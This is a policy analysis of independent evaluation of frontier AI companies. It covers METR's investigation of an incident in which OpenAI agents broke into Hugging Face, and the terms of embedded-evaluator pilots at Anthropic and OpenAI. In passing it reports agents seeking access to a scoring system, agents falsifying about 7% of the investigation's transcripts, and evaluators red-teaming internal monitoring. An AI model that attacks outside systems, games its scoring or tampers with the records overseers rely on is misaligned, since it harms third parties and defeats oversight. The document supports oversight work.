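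OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time the team traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data, since it could have let METR publish the earlier version with a warning. The check is worth copying. A reviewer with an independent list of events, such as emails or security alerts, can sample it and count how many of those events appear in the files the company handed over.

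The investigators then had more evidence than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained some serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR warned that it had probably not caught every mistake.

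The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, a reader did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR saw no specific sign that the readers had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. In similar investigations, a second model from another developer could check a random sample of the readings, and people could examine the cases where the two models disagreed. That would cost more, and both models might miss some of the same things.

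This makes some of the findings less reliable. For instance, the readers judged that 97 of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, and that this was the main motive for about 60 of them. METR had no time to inspect these judgements closely. The broad finding is more reliable than the percentages, because investigators read many of the messages themselves and OpenAI also described agents trying to satisfy a check that did not exist.

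The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created as experiments. The ones METR found were all small and obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Air-crash investigators don't usually have to worry about deliberately falsified evidence, but future AI investigations will need records that the agents can't alter.

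### Publication, and the case for secrecy

The Columbia board released its report to NASA, Congress, the White House, the astronauts' families and the public at the same time, so NASA had no chance to soften it first. BP published the Baker Panel's report in full, despite its severe criticism of the company. By contrast, OpenAI published only its own summary of the WilmerHale review.

The summary stated that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said on a podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both statements could be true, since a director may object to being misled about safety without thinking a product is dangerous. But without seeing the evidence, the public can't tell whether WilmerHale rejected her account or accepted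 it but didn't consider it sufficient grounds for dismissal.

METR's report is an intermediate case. Under the agreement, METR could always describe the scope and main terms of the inquiry, but METR wrote that OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI let METR directly quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used, which might have helped readers understand why the model behaved as it did.

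METR reduced the harm by marking important redactions and stating at the top that nothing else OpenAI had removed was important to its conclusions. This helps readers far more than a blank space would, but they must still rely on METR's judgement. METR was frank about the pressures on it. It took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected some of its choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

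METR deserves credit for disclosing these pressures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, with the evaluator keeping editorial control. That arrangement would have left METR with less to negotiate.

There are three serious arguments for keeping such reviews confidential. The first is that publishing a lawyer's report can forfeit legal privilege, the usual confidentiality between lawyer and client. This was a practical concern for OpenAI, because Elon Musk had sued the company and Altman about a week before the summary came out. If companies expected lawyers' reports to become public, they might also ask their lawyers fewer hard questions.

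Legal privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying events. A company can publish a timeline of what happened without publishing its lawyers' advice. It can also arrange from the start for lawyers to give private advice and someone else to write a factual report for the public. Privilege is a weak excuse when a company uses a secret review to reassure people, because the company then benefits from the conclusions without letting anyone test them.

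Witness candour is a stronger reason for secrecy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board promised witnesses confidentiality so that they would speak openly. They did not testify under oath, and only the board's 13 members and a few staff could read their statements. The board promised to tell NASA and Congress if it found evidence of crimes or wilful negligence, and it let congressional committees see some statements under a special agreement.

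But the board kept confidential mainly the witness statements and details of the astronauts' deaths. It published its reasoning and conclusions, including the unflattering ones. Protecting witnesses therefore justifies removing names and quotations, but not withholding a whole report. In a small company, colleagues may still recognise a witness from the details, so the reviewers might have to leave out more.

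Security can also justify redactions. A full account of how the agents got out could help criminals, and future models might learn the same methods if developers trained them on it. But the notes in METR's report usually give intellectual property, not security, as the reason for a redaction. Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, published a report four weeks before OpenAI's that included lines of code. Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical, and it also omitted the exact instructions given to the agents.

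### What happened after the report

The Columbia board separated the recommendations NASA had to carry out before flying again from longer-term ones. At a hearing, the House Committee on Science's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, worried that NASA was already announcing changes to its safety organisation that did not address the problems the board had found. An outside task group that followed NASA's progress concluded in 2005 that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations for returning to flight. One of the three it had not fully met was to stop debris from coming off the fuel tank.

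NASA launched anyway that July. A large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the shuttle, and NASA did not fly another shuttle mission for almost a year. Because of the tracking, outsiders knew about the unfinished work before the launch, but this did not stop NASA from taking the risk.

BP followed the Baker Panel's advice and appointed an independent expert, Duane Wilson, to report on its progress for five years. Wilson had served on the panel, so he understood its recommendations but was unlikely to question them. In 2009, during his term, the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record fine of about $87 million because BP had not fixed many hazards at Texas City. BP later agreed to pay $50.6 million over the hazards it had failed to correct. An expert who tracks progress for the board is useful, but BP also needed a regulator who could penalize it for delays.

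After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new board committees, but it did not appoint anyone to report publicly on whether these measures worked.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI locked away the internal model, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The monitoring system pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

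These changes are substantial, and some were expensive. But METR's mandate excluded the fixes, so its report contains no independent assessment of whether they are adequate. OpenAI said outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had helped validate its key findings and identify improvements, but OpenAI had engaged those advisers itself. Several items listed under "Changes made" in the technical report were also unfinished, including tools for quickly shutting down a dangerous test anywhere in the company. Embedded evaluators have since begun examining parts of OpenAI's work under separate agreements.

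Charnock and colleagues recommend that after an embedded assessment, the developer publish which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out, and later publish its progress. This would also work after an incident, provided the reviewers are allowed to make recommendations. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). He called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. Such letters can bring out facts that the original mandate excluded, but they are a poor substitute for ongoing checks.

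At least one of OpenAI's claims would be fairly easy to check. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR has already worked with the relevant transcripts on OpenAI's premises, so it could return and run the monitor on them. A pass would be weaker evidence of the monitor's quality than it seems, because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The investigators should also test the monitor on incidents that its designers have never seen.

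## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: contract terms and first results

The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI, whereas an embedded evaluator stays for weeks or months and can look for problems before an incident reveals them. But the company still decides whom to invite, what to show them and, in part, what they may publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced terms for embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, after Amodei and Altman had made their pledges. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The phrase suggests that no court could enforce it.

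### Anthropic's agreements with METR and Accenture

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive information. A broad redaction right could still let Anthropic remove most of what would make a report convincing.

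Anthropic says it keeps some information private because releasing it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, as with details of computing power or training. The evaluators are supposed to see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. It took no fee for its work there in the autumn, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The two organisations also know each other well. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Familiarity is a reasonable worry, because Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported slightly fewer violations when someone on the team had visited before.

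METR seems to have lost little, if any, future work at Anthropic by criticizing the company honestly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and to the difficulty of getting accurate answers. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. However, Amodei had by then publicly named METR as the kind of evaluator he wanted, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing.

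Accenture, a consulting firm, is a very different choice. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team to attack models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

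Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its programmers rely on Claude every day, so it is in some sense operationally dependent on Anthropic.

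Accenture has many other clients, and by DeAngelo's reasoning this should keep it honest, because it has a lot to lose if someone exposes a lenient report. But it earns money by helping those businesses and governments adopt AI, and a damning report on Claude could worry them. Accenture may still do good technical work, but a clean report from it should reassure outsiders less than an equally thorough one from an evaluator without these ties.

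Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help if at least two of them examined the same question independently, as state and federal bank examiners do. If each evaluator takes a separate topic, none of them checks another's work.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines a different subject and gets access to the systems and records that OpenAI considers necessary for that subject.

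Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, the team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that tough testing does not make them attempt this, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The team will have access to selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from different stages of training, training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

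These claims are about what the models do, whereas PwC tested whether Facebook had operated the controls its managers listed, and so missed a danger that was not on the list. If Apollo finds good evidence for all four claims, readers will learn more about OpenAI's models than they would from a certificate that OpenAI had followed its own procedures. However, Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test the training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may now be partly judging methods it helped to shape.

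Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement.

A company's formal attestation is more reliable than the word of an employee, who may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it also lets the company choose which facts to confirm. Suppose Apollo hears 20 facts that it cannot verify independently, 10 reassuring and 10 worrying. OpenAI confirms nine of the reassuring facts and three of the worrying ones. The published report then contains 12 facts, 75% of them reassuring rather than 50%. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. In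 this example, readers would learn that eight facts were missing, but not that seven of them were worrying.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. This limit improves on a general right to redact, and it would be stronger if an outsider decided whether each request complied.

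Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a shorter and narrower pilot. It will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the test's designers wanted. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot will last six weeks from early December and give Transluce access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw written reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts from past training and testing. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment.

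Two of the terms strengthen Transluce's position. It will publish what extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, so OpenAI can't keep a refusal private. It will also give its complete findings, before any redaction, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. The directors on the committee have more authority than the researchers whose tests Transluce is examining.

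The weakest term bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one such model. If Transluce had found a warning sign in that model in June under these terms, it could have told the committee but not the public. The pilot might therefore lead OpenAI to correct a dangerous fault in its newest models, but outsiders would learn nothing from it about whether those models are safe.

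METR's assignment looks broader within its subject. It will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, whereas in the Hugging Face inquiry it had to work through a fixed list of questions. It can also run experiments on different saved versions of the model. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

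Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is closer to a consultant. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to debug and monitor training runs, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the price shows how much a company can offer an evaluator besides a fee, and OpenAI could make another offer.

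| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic invites the evaluators | OpenAI chose all four organisations and must approve each Transluce employee |
| Pay | No fee for METR's autumn work; Anthropic pays Accenture | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Duration | METR: ongoing, under Amodei's pledge. Accenture: investment planned over five years | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |
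| Systems | METR: employee-like access | Selected models, data and records, which vary by evaluator |
| Staff | METR: employee-like access; about 15 interviews in the autumn assessment | Apollo: pre-approved employees, and others only after telling OpenAI |
| Redaction | METR's November reports: any non-public information | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce: non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
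| Disputes | METR may tell readers when redactions affected a finding | Transluce: OpenAI's executives, then the board's safety committee |
| Job moves and conflicts | METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic | The programme has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods |

Anthropic gives its evaluators more access, but the terms Apollo negotiated with OpenAI let the company redact less than METR's terms with Anthropic did. Broad access may matter more to an evaluator investigating whether staff ignored a warning, while permission to publish may matter more to one whose conclusions rest on a few trade secrets.

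OpenAI's pilots are too new to have produced much. Transluce was due to start only in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into 2027. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications contained nothing newer than 5 November. So the available results come from METR's earlier work at the two companies.

### Tests of the companies' monitoring

METR found several gaps in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. It found them during a three-week pilot at Anthropic, which it described in March 2026, and a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research that summer. Anthropic has since fixed some of the gaps. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting the safeguards it relies on in production, but METR has not checked the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

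An outsider sending prompts to a finished model could hardly have found these gaps. Rein and Kaufman read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They gave OpenAI's research and security staff a 61-page report. The public account followed on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. Such a delay gives a company time to fix problems before potential attackers can read about them.

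This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators at AI companies can be effective, because they found specific faults and the companies responded. It is weaker evidence of how secure the systems are now, since OpenAI was already changing its monitoring during the exercise and Rein and Kaufman did not assess those changes. A back-check by a different team would show whether the repairs work and whether the first team missed anything. METR's planned second assessment at OpenAI could show whether the repairs work, but the same organisation may again miss whatever it missed the first time.

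### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

The most ambitious embedded assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Amodei had given this acceleration as one reason he wanted the industry to slow down. If models improve twice as fast, a company has half as long to test each new level of ability before the next one arrives.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal figures on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.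 Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public measurement behind the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

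The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than those of its rivals. Many of the tests have also become too easy, which leaves models little room to show further improvement.

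The ratio also depends on the starting period. Suppose that Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and now rises by 19, which gives the ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and 12 points a year would have been normal, using the normal rate lowers the ratio to about 1.6, though Anthropic's current pace is the same. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

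METR also guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation.

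METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck in the results and writes that a naive extrapolation would put AI that can fully improve itself less than a year away. METR published no such forecast. Test scores on well-defined tasks may also be a poor measure of whether a model can choose a promising line of research or notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

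The assessment also let outsiders compare what Anthropic tells the public with what it writes privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

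A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's public statement could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3 and could not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to the threshold, even though the statement was not false. An evaluator who sees both versions of a report can catch this kind of misleading precision, which no outside test of a model would reveal.

A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can take the threshold finding fairly seriously even without all the evidence, because METR had little reason to invent a disagreement. The finding of low risk is closer to a clean report, so its value depends much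 more on what METR saw and how freely it could judge.

It is harder to tell whether the headline estimate helps or hurts Anthropic. Rapid progress worries safety researchers and may invite regulation, but it also impresses investors and customers. We therefore can't assume that METR's conclusion is true on the grounds that Anthropic would have wanted a different one.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

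Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

This is a stronger reason for secrecy than most companies can give. A detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its speed would help rivals do the same, so a report meant to warn about a dangerous race could speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much of the removed material was dangerous to publish and how much was only valuable to Anthropic.

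METR reduced the damage from limits on disclosure by listing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on that material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

METR's final range of about 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from its different analyses of the public index, so the private evidence does not seem to have made the estimate of overall speed much more precise. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. The private evidence probably mattered more for explaining the acceleration and judging whether it would continue, so readers may have lost more there. Outsiders such as Mowshowitz are now extrapolating on those questions without it.

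METR had much less trouble in an earlier project. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using the companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it marked, no removed information was important to its conclusions. This may be mostly because the two projects covered different subjects. Evaluators can often explain why an agent might misbehave without revealing how a company trains its models, but it is hard to explain how fast a company's research is moving without describing the work itself.

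The November reports also state that, under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". That sounds broader than Anthropic's October announcement, which gave security and commercial sensitivity as the reasons for secrecy. METR may have been working under older terms, since it began the assessment in August, a month before Amodei's pledge and two months before the announcement. Or the announcement may have described only how Anthropic expects to use a broad contractual right.

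The narrower description might have changed little in this assessment, because most of the removed evidence seems to have been commercially sensitive information about training. It would matter far more if METR found that a manager had skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. That finding would be non-public, but publishing it wouldn't help hackers or rival developers. Anthropic could remove it under the broad right, but would struggle to justify this with the reasons it gave in October. A contract that lists the permitted grounds for redaction and excludes embarrassment would settle the matter in advance.

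Anthropic also dropped one of the planned checks midway through METR's work, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but this was the kind of thing Amodei wanted evaluators to verify, and a company that can withdraw a question partway through can avoid an answer it expects to dislike. METR was at least able to tell readers about the change.

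METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest too. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. A cooling-off period, like the two years that a corporate monitor must wait before working for the monitored company, would make job offers less tempting. It might also make it harder for evaluators to recruit, since they compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

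### Narrow access and missing standards

Many complaints about OpenAI's programme are that its terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said such conversations "help you find your blind spots." She also objected that none of the assessors could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another.

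The Hugging Face breach supports her, because what some employees had noticed did not reach the people in charge. Evaluators might learn why from messages between employees, or from talking to an engineer whom nobody had thought to put on a list, but not from transcripts of the agents' behaviour.

There are reasonable objections to giving evaluators access to everything. Internal messages contain legal advice, medical details and private complaints about colleagues. Evaluators also give attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they obtained no sensitive information. These risks justify company laptops, security checks and limits on copying data, but they are a weaker reason to keep evaluators from reading relevant work messages on OpenAI's own machines.

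A company could let evaluators search the channels where teams discuss training and incidents, once a lawyer has removed private material. To discourage the lawyer from removing too much, the evaluators could examine a random sample of the removed messages under strict confidentiality. METR used a similar check on the transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry.

In reply, OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

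The lack of standards explains why the agreements differ, but not why OpenAI gives evaluators narrower access than Anthropic does. Anthropic also noted in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and it still gave METR much wider access. Evaluators have begun to develop standards themselves, and Transluce will document its working conditions according to a standard called AEF-1.

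Starting with a six-week pilot is still defensible because it can reveal practical problems before a larger team arrives. The foreclosure review showed how badly a huge review can go without a trial run. Transluce and OpenAI both intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If its terms still exclude most employees and all results on internal models, inexperience will be hard to accept as the reason.

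### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, between Altman's pledge and the start of the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to the Associated Press, the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

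The researchers dispute this and don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. According to Koch, Wang admitted opening an executive's email by accident after an OpenAI error had left it accessible, and said she reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR.

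Koch and his two co-authors conclude that OpenAI punished people for sharing information with evaluators after promising to share it. They help AI whistleblowers, so they have a clear point of view on the dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information or risking a lawsuit. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a sensible rule or did their jobs in a way that managers disliked.

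The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Suppose an engineer knows that a safety test was badly designed and is deciding whether to tell an evaluator. If she thinks speaking carries a 2% chance of losing a job worth $5 million in future pay and shares, the expected cost to her is $100,000, and she gains little personally in return. A dismissal that colleagues don't understand raises their estimate of the risk, even if the person dismissed had done something quite different.

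The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That is plausible, though no one has measured it. Such an effect would be a particular problem for Apollo, because an employee outside the approved list knows that OpenAI will hear about the approach before any real conversation begins.

The approved list could also help, because the people on it have clear permission to talk and may speak more freely than they would under vague rules. Such permission may have been what was missing from the disputed contacts between OpenAI's researchers and outside groups. But OpenAI decides who is on the list, and it may not include an engineer who knows something awkward for the company.

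OpenAI could still give employees clear permission to speak without choosing everyone the evaluators interview. It could publish a rule that any employee may discuss safety with an embedded evaluator on company premises, name the few subjects that need prior approval, and promise not to retaliate against anyone who follows the rule in good faith. Boeing accepted a ban on retaliation in its 2025 agreement. Evaluators could then report how many employees had approached them and how many of those conversations the company had delayed or refused, without identifying anyone.

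## Proposals for monitors and auditors in AI companies, tested against the evidence

Evaluators, researchers, legislators and company heads have proposed firmer arrangements than the first contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most proposals detail what a reviewer may see and publish, though there is almost no research on this. Fewer would take the choice of reviewer away from the company, although the Gujarat trial suggests that doing so could matter a great deal.

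### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It appeared on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, and sets five conditions.

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
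2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can talk to the board without going through managers.
4. The company can't punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding survives it.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

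The first contracts fall short of several of these proposals. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic.

The third condition allows redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. This would stop a company from hiding a skipped safety test. But it might not have helped readers of METR's November report on Anthropic much, because details of how a company trains its models are also intellectual property.

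The ban on payments that depend on findings is weak on its own. Plants in Gujarat didn't need to offer a bonus for a clean report, because every auditor knew the plant could hire someone else the next year. The fourth condition deals with this better, but the signatories don't say where the secure funding would come from. They also don't say who should choose the evaluators, so presumably the company would.

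Many of the signatories work for evaluators, which may help explain why the letter focuses more on protecting evaluators from companies than on checking the evaluators. It contains nothing like Gujarat's back-checks. Publishing disagreements could partly make up for this, but only where at least two evaluators have examined the same thing.

The letter also points to AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. If every contract started from the same terms, readers could easily see which terms a company had refused. But standard working conditions don't provide an agreed test of whether a model is safe.

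### GovAI's plan for permanent assessments

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, want evaluators inside the company continuously. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how well the company monitors its AI agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models stay aligned throughout training and use. The company would grant any relevant request for access unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell the evaluators. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

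The main argument for permanent reviewers is that AI companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a review soon goes out of date. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company that chooses when it is reviewed may pick a time when it expects good results. An evaluator already on site can get problems fixed quickly. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that a bug had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

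The evidence on corporate monitors gives some support to making evaluators permanent, because companies behaved better while a monitor was there and may have slipped back afterwards. But a permanent evaluator has more time to grow close to the staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings periodically, which fits King's laboratory result that group pressure can counteract an auditor's bias.

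Charnock and colleagues are more cautious about the reporting line. Evaluators would take their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. They treat reporting to a government as a later extension, for cases where the company's own bodies have failed to act. They worry that companies wouldn't volunteer to host evaluators who could report them.

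That is a realistic concern, but escalating in stages takes time. In the Hugging Face case, the attack began only two weeks after the security alert of 27 June. An evaluator who had waited for a manager and then a board to respond could easily have been too late. Corporate monitors usually avoid this delay by sending their reports to the company and prosecutors at the same time.

The paper's seven design questions cover scope, evidence, length, timing, terms, publication and escalation. They leave out selection and payment, except for a warning against commercial ties and payments that depend on findings. The paper and the Forum's letter are not independent endorsements of the same ideas, because two of the paper's authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, signed the letter. Both also helped write AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

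### Audits required by law in Illinois and Europe

The Illinois audits will be compulsory from 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

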